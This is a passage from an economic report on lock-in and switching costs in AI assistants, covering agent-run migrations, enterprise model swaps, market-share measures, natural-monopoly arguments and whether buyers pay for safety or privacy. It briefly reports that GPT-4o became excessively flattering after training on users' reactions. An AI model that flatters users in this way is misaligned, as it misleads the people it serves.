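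Amazon cites safety and openness in its objections to Muse. It says the agent does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them. Amazon also complained that agents bypass the personalized parts of its shopping pages, which is as much a commercial objection as a safety one. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

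The two motives are hard to separate. A shop that can identify an agent can trace a fraudulent order and warn the customer, but it can also shut out a competitor's agent. Amazon has its own shopping assistants, so it gains from excluding others whether or not its safety worries are justified. The outcome determines how much the gardener would lose by switching assistants. If Amazon admitted only a few approved agents, a safer agent left off the list could do less for her. All this assumes that people want to shop through agents, which Bishop (2026) treats as an open question in *Amazon’s fight with Meta*.

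### Can an agent do the moving?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that agents make leaving easier, whereas the table of things to rebuild suggests they make it harder. They say most people who stay with a bank or a payroll system do so because of the hassle of leaving, such as transferring records and updating regular payments. These tasks are tedious but have clear tests of success, such as whether a payment went through. An agent can match the fields of the old system to those of the new one, test the connections and run both systems side by side until the new one is stable. Catalini and colleagues expect this to push the labour cost of switching towards zero.

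Their argument applies to much of the gardener's set-up. A new agent could read her exported skills and rewrite them for its own tools, recreate her schedule and guide her through the log-ins. It could also make multi-homing easier by keeping two assistants' calendars and instructions in sync, so she wouldn't have to choose between them right away.

She still has to check the new set-up. Suppose it has forty items, counting every connector, schedule, skill and spending rule, and that each takes ten minutes to rebuild by hand. Moving takes 400 minutes. If an agent does the rebuilding and she spends two minutes checking each item, it takes 80. But before she used an agent at all, she had perhaps five saved instructions, which took 50 minutes to move by hand. With these invented figures, automation cuts the time needed to move by four fifths, but she is still harder to win over than when she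 used plain chat. With fewer than 25 items, she would be easier to win over. Both sides of the argument can therefore be right, since automation makes moving easier and larger set-ups make it harder. The net effect depends on how fast people's set-ups grow compared with how fast the time needed to check each item falls.

Some checks take far longer than two minutes. In Catalini and colleagues' model, the cost of verifying a task rises in proportion to the time it takes to learn whether the result was right. A broken calendar connector shows up the same day. But if the move in March loses a yearly reminder to renew her liability insurance, she may not find out until the following February. A complete list of scheduled tasks from the old assistant would let her spot the missing reminder immediately, so a good export makes her setup easier to check as well as to rebuild.

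An agent cannot recover information that the old supplier will not release. Catalini and colleagues count context that cannot be exported among the few durable forms of lock-in, and for the gardener this includes preferences that her assistant inferred but never displayed. An agent can copy her contacts and announce a new email address, but it cannot make clients use it, and some will keep writing to the old one. Responsibility for mistakes is another obstacle, especially for companies, which may stay with a payroll supplier because it takes responsibility for errors in their tax filings. The same problem arises on a smaller scale if a migration leaves two agents running and both order the same £600 of hedging, because someone has to pay for the second delivery.

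The new agent also needs permission to log in to the old assistant's website as the user, much as Comet logs in to Amazon, if that is the only way to copy her schedules and settings. Catalini and colleagues think that if the law treats an agent as its user, she can insist on this access and switching becomes much easier, but if the law treats it as automated traffic, companies can keep it out on security grounds. The Ninth Circuit leaned towards the first view, on one set of facts and under two computer-access laws. Amazon's contract claims now test whether a company can keep agents out through its terms of use. An AI lab could write similar terms to keep its customers.

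Catalini and colleagues offer a theory and did not time any real migrations. A useful test would give people with working agents a deadline to move to a rival, let half of them use the new agent to do it, and count the hours spent and the errors that surfaced over the following year. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that agents will abolish lock-in is best supported for work that is easy to check, and weakest where a former supplier or a shop can refuse the agent access.

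## What ties a company to its AI supplier?

Engineers can often switch an application from one lab's model to another's by changing a single line of code, but getting the application to work as well as before takes longer. In October 2026 the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, and 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working system during the past year. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 70% of these swaps took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% took more than a month. Only 13% took almost no effort. In 45% of cases, performance dropped and the company had to rework the application, or it went back to the old model.

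### The parts of a company's AI system

Suppose one of the nurseries that supply the gardener has 200 employees and its own assistant for trade customers. When a landscaper asks whether 300 hornbeams can arrive before Easter, the software searches the nursery's documents for its delivery rules and sends them to a model along with the question. The model can also look up stock and reserve plants. VentureBeat did not ask which parts of their systems companies had to rework, so these ratings are estimates based on how each part works:

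| Part | What a new supplier requires | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | A new account, key and address for requests | Easy |
| Prompts and tests | Rerunning the tests and rewriting instructions that no longer work | Moderate |
| Fine-tuned model | Training and testing a new one | Hard |
| Search index | Sometimes, processing every document again | Easy to moderate |
| Access permissions | Recreating and checking the rules on who may see what | Moderate to hard |
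| Agent workflows | Rebuilding them, if they run on the old lab's platform | Hard |
| Security approval | A review by lawyers and security staff | Slow |
| Staff training | Teaching people new habits | Moderate |
| Cloud spending commitment | Nothing, if the same cloud sells the new model | Easy, or very costly |

Prompts are easy to copy, but engineers often write them to correct one model's mistakes. An engineer at the nursery may have added a stern instruction never to promise delivery dates because the first model kept doing so. A new model that takes instructions more literally might then refuse to discuss delivery at all. Testing the new model on saved questions with approved answers would reveal the problem before customers encountered it, so a company with good tests can switch suppliers more easily.

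Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a company's own examples, creates a stronger tie. The nursery could keep its examples, but it would have to repeat the training on the new model. PayPal had this problem while developing an agent to help shoppers research and buy products. According to Marshall, it moved to a smaller, faster model and fine-tuned it, which improved accuracy but not enough. PayPal later decided to fine-tune less, partly because each new model meant doing the work again. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) found that large companies have also shifted away from fine-tuning, which loosens this tie, and now rely more on written prompts and on using different models for different tasks.

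The search index is a smaller obstacle to changing suppliers than it may seem. To search by meaning, software cuts documents into passages and uses an embedding model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages on similar subjects. Numbers from different embedding models can't be compared, so changing the embedding model means processing every document again, which mostly takes computer time. If the nursery keeps the index in its own database and changes only the model that writes the answers, it can keep using the same index.

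Permissions need more care, because a mistake could let a salesperson find out everyone's salary by asking a chatbot. An assistant built into the company's office software can use the access rules already in place, but an outside supplier has to copy them and keep the copy up to date. This helps established software companies. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 65% of companies preferred an established supplier's AI product when one was available, citing trust, easier purchasing and integration with their existing systems.

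A company with several agents also needs a control plane, the software that determines which agents exist, what each can access and who is responsible for them. If a lab supplies the control plane, the company has to rebuild it to replace the lab. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey in which 26% of companies expected their main control plane to be a model provider's own service by the end of the year. Another 33% expected to combine a provider's tools with outside ones. When asked for their main concern about letting a provider run the control plane, 28% chose inflexibility across models and tools, and 16% chose lock-in. These two concerns overlap a good deal, so the 16% figure probably understates how much lock-in worries these companies.

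Exported files and conversations may not show why people made particular decisions. Zinner (2026), in *Owned AI*, imagines a software team and a policy team that both keep their finished work when a contract with an AI supplier ends. The programmers can still find the reasons for each change in their own records. The policy team discussed its reasons with the supplier's assistant and never wrote them down elsewhere, so it can no longer explain its own documents.

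Security reviews and cloud contracts can also tie a company to its AI supplier. The Center for a New American Security's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) argues that companies and governments tend to be more cautious buyers than consumers. A new lab may therefore wait for a security review long after the customer's engineers are ready to switch. Many large companies have also promised to spend a certain amount with Amazon, Google or Microsoft in return for a discount on cloud computing. If the same cloud sells the rival lab's models, the company can switch labs and still meet its commitment. If not, it may have to pay the new lab and still owe the cloud provider what it promised to spend, although the EU's Data Act limits what cloud providers can charge customers for leaving.

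### What one change of supplier costs

Suppose the nursery wants to move its trade assistant to another lab whose model costs 20% less. A manager lists everything that depends on the current lab and requests security approval for the new one. Meanwhile, engineers collect 500 past questions with staff-approved answers. They run the questions through the new model, rewrite the prompts where it fails, and repeat until it does at least as well as the old model.

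Next, they check that the model can use the stock and booking tools and cannot reveal one customer's prices to another. They give the new version to one customer in twenty for two weeks. If complaints don't rise, they move everyone else to it and keep the old account open for a month in case something breaks. Then they cancel the old keys and ask the old lab to delete the nursery's data.

VentureBeat's survey measures how much engineering time swaps take, and more than a third took over a month. If a swap takes two engineers five weeks, at $4,000 each a week, it costs $40,000.

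Whether switching is worth the $40,000 depends on how much the nursery spends on AI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payment data from Ramp, a corporate card company, whose median business customer spends $16.32 per employee on AI each month. At that rate the nursery would spend $3,264 a month, save $653 of it by switching and take just over five years to recover the $40,000. At $10,200 per employee a month, which is typical of the heaviest-spending 1% of firms, it would recover the money in three days.

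A company that spends so much would have more applications to move. But rewriting and testing one application costs about the same whether it answers a hundred questions a day or a million, while the saving from switching grows with every question. Kharazian also finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. These businesses may therefore have the strongest financial reason to leave.

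The nursery might also save money by staying. When Anthropic replaced its Claude Fable model with version 5.2 in November 2026, it cut the price by 20%. If the nursery's current lab did the same, the nursery would get the whole saving without a new contract or security review, though it would still have to test the new version.

### Gateways and routers

A gateway is software that passes requests from a company's applications to the labs' models. The nursery's assistant sends every request to the gateway in one format, and the gateway converts it to the format the chosen lab uses. A router, often part of the gateway, picks a model for each request. It might send a question about opening hours to a cheap model and a complicated order to an expensive one.

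A gateway lets the nursery move gradually. It can give a rival lab the simplest questions first, compare the results and add more later. If its usual lab has an outage, the gateway can redirect requests to another within seconds. The nursery can also bargain better over price, since the lab knows its customer could send the next thousand questions elsewhere.

But someone still has to check the answers. Tetrate, a start-up that sells automatic routing, told VentureBeat that it cannot yet fully tell which model suits which task, and its customers try the feature with one team before using it widely. Sudhanshu Bist of Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, would let a small model finish a coding challenge that a larger one had started, but he would probably keep the existing model in a system that customers depend on.

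Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, thinks the harness around a model affects results more than the choice among the best models does. If he is right, a company with its own harness, and tools that use the Model Context Protocol, could switch to another supplier's model more easily than a company that gets its harness from a lab, even if the latter uses a gateway.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken the tie further. Several hosting companies may offer the same model, so a customer could change host and keep its prompts, tests and fine-tuning. Blake (2026) reports in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* that these models' share of companies' token traffic rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. Tokens are the fragments of text by which labs measure and bill usage. The figures come from Databricks, which sells a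 platform for running many models and so benefits from the trend.

Companies seem to use these models alongside the leading labs' models, not in place of them. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that 96.4% of businesses that paid for platforms offering hundreds of models, including open-weight ones, also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Much of the recent cost-cutting has also kept spending with these two labs. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* describes companies that set limits on the most expensive models, with much of the growth going to OpenAI's and Anthropic's cheaper ones. This holds down what a lab can charge, but the customer still depends on the same lab.

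### Market shares and changes of supplier

Several of the most widely quoted figures on corporate AI come from investors in the labs. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) is the work of a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Wang and colleagues work for Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. Ramp's figures come from card and bill payments, and VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) from a survey by the news site. They disagree about who is ahead:

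| Source | Period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | September 2026 | Companies' spending on access to models for their own software | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% |
| Wang and colleagues | January 2026 | Spending on models by 100 large companies | OpenAI about 56% |
| Kharazian | October 2026 | Share of Ramp's business customers paying each lab | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6%, SpaceXAI 6.3% |
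| VentureBeat | September 2026 | Share of companies using each supplier | Google 68%, OpenAI 41% |

Each investor found that the lab it backs was in the lead, which is a reason for caution, but differences in method could also explain the results. Wang and colleagues surveyed only large companies, eight months before Menlo's survey, and left out AI coding start-ups. VentureBeat counted Google's cloud customers as well as users of its models. Ramp's data leave out many large companies that buy through a cloud provider or use another company's payment cards.

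Microsoft hardly appears in counts of model suppliers because its strength is in finished products. Wang and colleagues found that its Copilot products led among large companies in both office chat and coding. A company that buys Copilot depends mainly on Microsoft, which can change the underlying model without customers having to switch products.

In Menlo's figures, Anthropic's share rose from 40% to 55% in a year and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. These shifts are weak evidence that companies can switch easily, because the market was also growing very fast. Menlo estimates that total corporate spending on using AI rose 5.4-fold over the same period. If spending on model access grew at that rate, then for every $100 companies spent in the first year, they spent $540 in the second. Google's part would have gone from $21 to about $49, so its share could have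 more than halved even if no customer left.

Direct questions about switching give better evidence. Tully, Das and colleagues (2025) surveyed over 150 technical leaders for Menlo's *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. BigDATAwire reports that only 11% of teams had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier and 23% had changed nothing. So only one in seven of the teams that changed models also changed supplier. VentureBeat's higher figure of 47% for 2026 is not comparable, because it could include companies that swapped one OpenAI model for another.

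The 11% does not show that the other teams were locked in, because a team that expects its current supplier to match a rival within a few months may reasonably wait. Still, in an IBM survey of 1,000 executives, reported by Rallies, 71% said that changing their main AI supplier would be difficult. IBM sells software and advice in this market, so it has an interest in the answer.

Companies are much more willing to add a supplier than to drop one. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 81% of respondents used or were testing models from at least three families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Dataiku reports a Harris Poll survey in which 81% of 600 chief information officers expected to rely on at least two model providers in 2026. In a survey by Box's *Change*, 44% said that using several models was the best way to expand their use of AI, and 23% said they standardized on one. Dataiku and Box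 both sell products that work with several models.

Payment data confirm the trend. Kharazian found in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16% of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, twice as many as a year before. By October 2026, 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 56.8% paid for any AI. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both, about half of all the businesses that bought AI.

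Having two suppliers doesn't necessarily make either one easy to replace. Kharazian suggests that engineers may prefer one model and the sales team another, so each team could be as tied to its own lab as before. Or companies may be trying out a second lab and will later settle on one. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, gives some evidence of deliberate caution. The median company in VentureBeat's data ran three platforms for coordinating agents, partly to avoid lock-in and partly because it did not fully trust any one supplier's security controls.

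### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever those people were. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone, according to the Harvard Law Review. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, and that the government had never before enforced export controls against an AI model already in use. Customers had little reason to expect the order, because ten days earlier the White House had set up voluntary reviews of new models and said that it was not creating a licensing requirement (HSF Kramer, 2026). Access returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model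 Licensing System* (October 2026).

If the nursery's assistant had used Fable 5, it would have lost its model for 19 days. If the company had begun a five-week move to another lab on the day of the order, it would have finished in mid-July, after Fable 5 was back. Switching to an older Claude model would have been quicker, since the order covered only the two newest. A second supplier helps in an emergency only if engineers have already tested the application with that supplier's models.

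Keeping a second supplier ready is a form of insurance. Suppose that, after the initial set-up, the nursery's engineers spend two days a month testing the alternative, which costs $19,200 a year at $800 a day. If each day without the assistant costs $5,000, a 19-day withdrawal costs $95,000, and the testing pays for itself if such a withdrawal is likely roughly once every five years or more often. Avoiding shorter disruptions adds to the benefit. Executives in the IBM survey reported an average of six AI disruptions in two years, from causes such as price rises, usage restrictions and the retirement of models. Once the nursery has prepared for an emergency, it can also switch more cheaply for other reasons, including a rival's better safety.

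The withdrawal did not obviously drive businesses away from Anthropic. Ramp found that the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4%, while the share paying OpenAI fell by 0.1 points, to 39.5%. But a company that sent its work to OpenAI for three weeks while still paying for Claude would count as a customer of both, so these figures could miss a lot of temporary switching.

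Companies outside the United States have a further problem, because a second American lab is subject to the same export law as the first. *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (Axios, 2026) cites an unnamed technology industry source who said that customers around the world would find it harder to commit to American AI. A foreign company could guard against another order by keeping an open-weight model on its own servers, though that model would probably be less capable than the American labs' best.

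## Is the assistant market concentrated, and is lock-in the reason?

Among consumers, ChatGPT leads on every broad measure, but its share runs from under 40% to over 80% depending on what one counts.

### Measures of market share

Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) counts the people who use each assistant through its app or website. On this measure, ChatGPT fell below half of the market for the first time in March 2026. By May, ChatGPT had 46.4% and Gemini had 27.7%, according to Hale's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (2026). The American Bazaar adds that Claude had 10.3% and that Grok, Perplexity, DeepSeek and Meta AI each had less than 5%.

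Counting users gives someone who opens Gemini twice a month the same weight as someone who uses ChatGPT all day. Zou therefore identified each person's main assistant, the one they use for most of their tasks. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58.2% of American users, Gemini for 25.4% and Claude for 7.0%.

The lowest figures for ChatGPT's share come from mobile app data. Apptopia's monthly brief *Gen AI Chatbots* (May 2026) gives it 38.1% of daily app users in the United States in April, with Gemini at about 25% and Claude at 13.1%. The highest and most recent figure is an estimate of more than 81% of sessions by Graphite, a marketing agency. Graphite adds up website visits and app sessions, so a person who returns ten times counts ten times. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that six chatbots had 76 billion sessions in September.

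| Source | Month in 2026 | What it counts | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Herfindahl-Hirschman index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apptopia | April | Daily users of mobile apps in the US | 38.1% | about 25% | 13.1% | at least 2,250 |
| Sensor Tower | May | People using the app or website | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | about 3,050 |
| Zou | June | Main assistant of US users | 58.2% | 25.4% | 7.0% | about 4,100 |
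| Graphite | September | Visits and app sessions | over 81% | – | – | at least 6,500 |

In Sensor Tower's figures, the squares of the three largest shares are 2,153, 767 and 106, which add up to 3,026. The smaller assistants can add only about 75 more. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market counts as highly concentrated when this sum is above 1,800, and every row of the table exceeds that threshold. The comparison is loose, because the agencies use the threshold to screen mergers and usually work from shares of sales, while most people who use assistants pay nothing.

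The gap between users and sessions mostly reflects how much people use each product. Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*, puts the average at about 215 minutes a month for a ChatGPT user, 120 for a Claude user and 100 for a Gemini user. If those averages hold for everyone Sensor Tower counted in May, ChatGPT had about 71% of the time people spent with the three. Many ChatGPT users evidently also use a rival, but they don't spend much time on it.

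### Trying a rival and relying on one

Zou recruited the 1,999 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All were American adults who had used an assistant in the past month. For each of six kinds of task, they named their main assistant and the one they would use if that was unavailable. Zou then weighted the answers to match the ages and education of AI users, who are younger and better educated than adults in general. Weighting the answers to match all adults instead would cut ChatGPT's share to 52% and raise Gemini's to about 31%, but the index would still be about 3,700.

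Most of these people had used more than one assistant. In the past month, 86% had used ChatGPT and 77% had used Gemini. But ChatGPT was the main assistant for 68% of its users, compared with 33% for Gemini and 21% for Claude. Difficulty in trying Gemini therefore doesn't explain why it remains in second place.

About 43% of respondents divided their tasks between assistants. The share was 51% among people who mainly used Claude and 38% among those who mainly used Gemini.

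Even 43% may be too high for the general public, since people who take online surveys for money probably try more software than most. As a rough check, Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found in February that 44% of American adults ever used ChatGPT and 24% used Gemini. Gemini therefore had just over half as many users as ChatGPT, compared with nine tenths in Zou's sample. Gemini may have grown in the four months between the surveys, but probably not enough to explain the gap. *State of Consumer AI 2025*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports even less overlap. For most of 2025, fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another big provider, and only 9% of consumers paid for more than one subscription among ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and the coding tool Cursor.

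Coding is the exception, with an index of about 2,900, much lower than for the market as a whole. Claude was the main assistant for 33% of the people who used AI to code, close behind ChatGPT's 39% and well ahead of Gemini's 15%. This may be because a coding assistant relies mostly on the project's files, which the programmer can open in any tool, while an assistant that gives personal advice depends more on old conversations. Claude may also be better at code. Either way, a rival can win users for one kind of work even if they keep ChatGPT for everything else.

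Zou also asked people to score their reasons for using their main assistant, out of five. Compared with users of other assistants, Claude's users gave the highest score for how well it suited them, 4.0, and the lowest for habit, 3.3. Gemini's users gave the lowest score for switching costs, 2.9. Zou doesn't report these scores for ChatGPT's users, the group that matters most here, but they must be above 3.3 for habit and above 2.9 for switching costs. Such scores would fit either moderate or strong lock-in. People are also poor judges of their own habits, and a one-time survey can't track whether they switch assistants.

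### The natural monopoly debate

A market can become concentrated without lock-in if one company can serve everybody more cheaply than several could, which economists call a natural monopoly. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) set out the case that AI is one, then reject it. They focus on the version by the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, which they consider representative of a wider literature that includes work by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra.

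The argument begins with the cost of training. A lab spends a great deal to train a model and very little to answer each question, so its average cost falls with every customer it adds. A newcomer has to spend a similar amount on training before it earns anything, and may never recover that money if competition pushes the price down to the cost of answering questions. Railways had the same problem in the nineteenth century, when a competing line between two towns would often have ruined both companies.

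Goldstein and Salib reply that the fixed cost is small relative to demand. They cite estimates of about $1 billion to train GPT-5 and perhaps $5 billion to run ChatGPT, against revenue of more than $13 billion for OpenAI in 2025. On those figures, one lab could serve the whole market for $6 billion, and two labs that each trained a model could do it for $7 billion, about 17% more. A single lab would still be cheaper, so the market meets the textbook definition of a natural monopoly. But the difference is small enough for a second lab to survive if some people prefer its product.

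This reply depends on what counts as a fixed cost. If research, failed experiments and salaries brought each lab's fixed cost to $10 billion, two labs would cost $25 billion in total and one would cost $15 billion. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading labs are making large losses, which they attribute mainly to research and growth. But a lab has to keep paying for research to stay at the frontier, so it seems wrong to leave all of that spending out of its fixed costs.

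Goldstein and Salib's better argument is about imitation. Training a model as good as last year's best is far cheaper than training this year's best, partly because the cost of reaching a given level halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million would cost $12.5 million two years later. In late 2024, the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3 model for just over $5 million, not counting earlier research. V3 was much better than GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI over $100 million. Goldstein and Salib argue that a second railway could soon have competed with the first if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months. They add that a few months of high profits may even be useful as a reward for building the next model.

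Cheap imitation helps to explain why so many companies offer a capable model, which is the market Goldstein and Salib are writing about. It does less to explain which assistant people use, and one assistant can dominate even when many good models are available. DeepSeek was the main assistant of only 0.6% of Zou's respondents, though it has done better worldwide. According to Sensor Tower, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek together took nearly 90% of the time people spent in assistant apps in early 2026.

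### Data and distribution

ChatGPT could also stay ahead through a data network effect, in which more users produce more data, the data improves the model, and the better model attracts more users. Narechania stresses that the first company in a market gets recent data from real customers before any competitor does.

Hagiu and Wright expect the advantage a lab gains from its users' data to be fairly weak. Goldstein and Salib agree, arguing that each further conversation improves a model less than the last, and that too much training on users' reactions can make it worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when GPT-4o became excessively flattering. Labs also now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a hard problem many times, software checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to the correct ones. A lab with few users can build the good problems and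 reliable checks this requires.

Reinforcement learning works best in subjects like mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. Software can't check whether the gardener's quote struck the right tone with a difficult client, but the gardener's reaction to the draft might indicate whether it did. User data could therefore matter more for everyday advice than for code, and Goldstein and Salib concede that it may become more important as labs train models on a wider range of work. The evidence so far still supports them. ChatGPT has had by far the most users since 2023, yet OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have each plausibly had the best model at some point.

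Google has a distribution advantage over ChatGPT because it can put Gemini in front of anyone with an Android phone. Huang credits this advantage for much of Gemini's growth in Europe, the United States, Japan and South Korea. Apptopia's September brief, *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), suggests that companies find it harder to keep a built-in audience than to reach one. Daily users of Microsoft's consumer Copilot app in the United States fell 84% between March and July, from 1.1 million to 181,000. Meta AI became the second most popular assistant app there in August, with 17.7% of daily users, but people also gave it up at a high rate. In Zou's survey two months earlier, 0.6% of respondents used it as their main assistant.

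Financial ties between companies may also keep new labs out. Shishene Jing, who worked on the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI partnerships, points out that Nvidia sells scarce chips to competing labs while owning stakes in some of them, but found no public evidence that Nvidia has favoured those labs. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has also agreed to supply Anthropic with computing capacity in a $45 billion deal, and might compete less fiercely with such a valuable customer. The index does not reflect these ties because it treats every lab as an independent rival.

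The simplest explanation for ChatGPT's lead is that it was the first assistant most people heard of, and they liked it. None of the other explanations fits especially well. Training costs limit the number of frontier labs but don't favour OpenAI over Google, distribution favours Google, and people who know both ChatGPT and Claude tend to rank Claude higher on trust. Lock-in could be helping to preserve the lead, but it cannot have created it, because nobody had a chat history to lose in 2022.

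### Losing share without losing users

ChatGPT's share of daily app users fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). As with Google's share of corporate spending, this change could come from market growth alone, if most new users chose other assistants. Someone who has never used an assistant gives up nothing by starting with Gemini, so the fall doesn't prove that ChatGPT's existing users are free to leave.

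Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) reports that an average of 655 million people visited AI websites each month, up 57% in a year. Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026) found that the whole market seems to grow when a lab launches a rival product.

Apptopia's worldwide figures show how large the effect could be. ChatGPT's share of daily users among seven leading apps fell from 73% in August 2025 to 57% in February 2026, according to Apptopia's March brief. According to its January brief, the market grew by 81% between June and December. These periods don't quite match, so the following calculation is only an illustration.

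Suppose there were 100 users at the start, 73 of them with ChatGPT, and 181 at the end. A 57% share of 181 is about 103 people, so ChatGPT could have fallen to 57% while keeping all 73 of its original users and winning 30 (37%) of the 81 newcomers, who were free to choose. One would expect such a wide gap between keeping existing users and attracting new ones if users were locked in, but also if the people who picked ChatGPT early were the ones who liked it best.

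By February, the number of people who opened ChatGPT's app each day had fallen for three months in a row worldwide and for four in the United States. Newcomers choosing Gemini can't cause such a fall, so some existing users must have left, used ChatGPT less often or moved from the app to the website. More left in March during the protest over the Pentagon deal, when uninstalls peaked at roughly 200% above their usual level, according to Huang. Claude's share of daily app users in the United States rose from 1.3% in December to 16.6% in July, then slipped to 14.4% in August.

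In the United States, the number of daily assistant app users, excluding Copilot, fell every month from June to August, ending 13.9% below its May peak. Holidays may account for part of the drop. If the market stays flat, one assistant can gain many users only by taking them from another, so changes in market share will become a better guide to switching.

Churn, the share of users who stop using a product in a given period, is more direct evidence. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* cites Apptopia data from early 2026 in which Claude and Grok tied for the second-lowest rate, at 36%. Meta AI's rate was 53% in August. The four largest American labs each kept fewer than half of their paying subscribers over a year, so switching costs can't be stopping the average user from leaving.

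Lock-in might still be trapping the heaviest users, even if average churn rates don't show it. Grok lost 28.2% of its daily users in the United States between April and June. *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026) reports that frequent users made up a growing share of those who remained over the same period, reaching 57%, which indicates that mostly casual users were leaving. People with a long history in an assistant have the most to lose by switching, but they also like it most, or they would not have used it so much. Churn rates cannot distinguish between these two reasons for staying.

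Researchers would need to follow everyone who used ChatGPT in a particular month and record, for each later month, whether they still used it and for how much of their work. They could then distinguish existing users leaving from new users choosing an assistant. To tell whether users stayed because of lock-in or satisfaction, researchers would also need to observe a change that made leaving easier without making any assistant better.

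Google's import tool came close to that, because when it launched in March 2026 it was available in the United States but not in the European Economic Area. If long-standing ChatGPT users were staying because they feared losing their history, more of them should have moved to Gemini in the United States than in, say, Germany. The difference should have been much smaller among people who had joined a few weeks earlier and had little to upload. The comparison with these newer users is needed because the Pentagon protest was driving Americans away from ChatGPT in the same month. OpenAI could measure the departures from its account records, and outside researchers could try the same test with volunteers who share their app and browser use.

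## Do buyers reward assistants that are safer?

The gardener will reward the safer rival she read about in the news only if she cares about the extra safety, can tell that it is real, and is willing to leave her current assistant. If 80% of a lab's users cared, a fifth of those could tell which assistant was safer, and half of that group were willing to move, a safer competitor would win only 8% of the lab's users.

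### What users would pay for privacy

The best evidence on whether users care comes from a choice experiment in Zou's survey, which estimated that users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations. Each respondent made six choices, each time picking one of two imaginary plans or turning both down. The plans varied at random in monthly price and in whether people reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its models on those conversations, and whether answers included sponsored content. The choices involved tasks the respondent already used AI for, some more sensitive than others.

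Zou inferred what each feature was worth to people without requiring them to name a price. In the statistical model, each feature and each dollar of price makes a plan more or less attractive, and chance accounts for the rest. Dividing a feature's effect by the effect of one dollar gives the feature's value in dollars. Human review put people off about as much as an extra $11.20 a month did.

| Feature | Worth per month | Worth for highly sensitive tasks | Rise in the chance of choosing the plan | Share of choices with this as main reason |
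|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | $15.24 | 11.6 points | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | about the same | 6.7 points | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | $4.35 | 3.1 points | 16% |

Price was the main reason for the other 38% of choices.

These features affect buyers' choices less than their dollar values suggest. If two equally attractive plans split the market evenly, adding a ban on human review to one would raise its share to about 62%, while adding a ban on training would raise it to only 53%. If switching to that plan also cost the equivalent of $5 a month, its share would be a little over 56% with the ban on human review and about 48% with the ban on training. The 48% is less than the 50% it would win with no ban and no switching cost.

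The experiment probably overstates how much a lab would earn from privacy in practice, because the choices were hypothetical and respondents saw each plan's data practices next to its price, which rarely happens when people choose a real assistant. The experiment also tested only features that benefit the user, such as keeping strangers from seeing their conversations. It did not test whether people would pay for a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks or is less likely to escape its developers' control.

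Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) studied card payments by 174 million consumers in *Competition in Generative AI*, which is also the source of the finding that 2.9% of Americans pay for a major AI service. They found that subscribers are very sensitive to price and switch more often around major model releases. Their preferences for particular companies are also much weaker than their taste for AI in general. If many subscribers strongly preferred a lab because it seemed safer, that should have shown up as loyalty to the lab. However, the study did not measure safety directly, and it leaves out everyone who uses a free plan.

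General worry about AI is a poor guide to what people will buy. A report by the think tank CNAS, which discusses how different customers view risk, cites a poll in which 57% of Americans thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite. It also notes that Americans have had mostly negative views of social media companies for several years, but that this has led to little new regulation.

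### Which labs people trust

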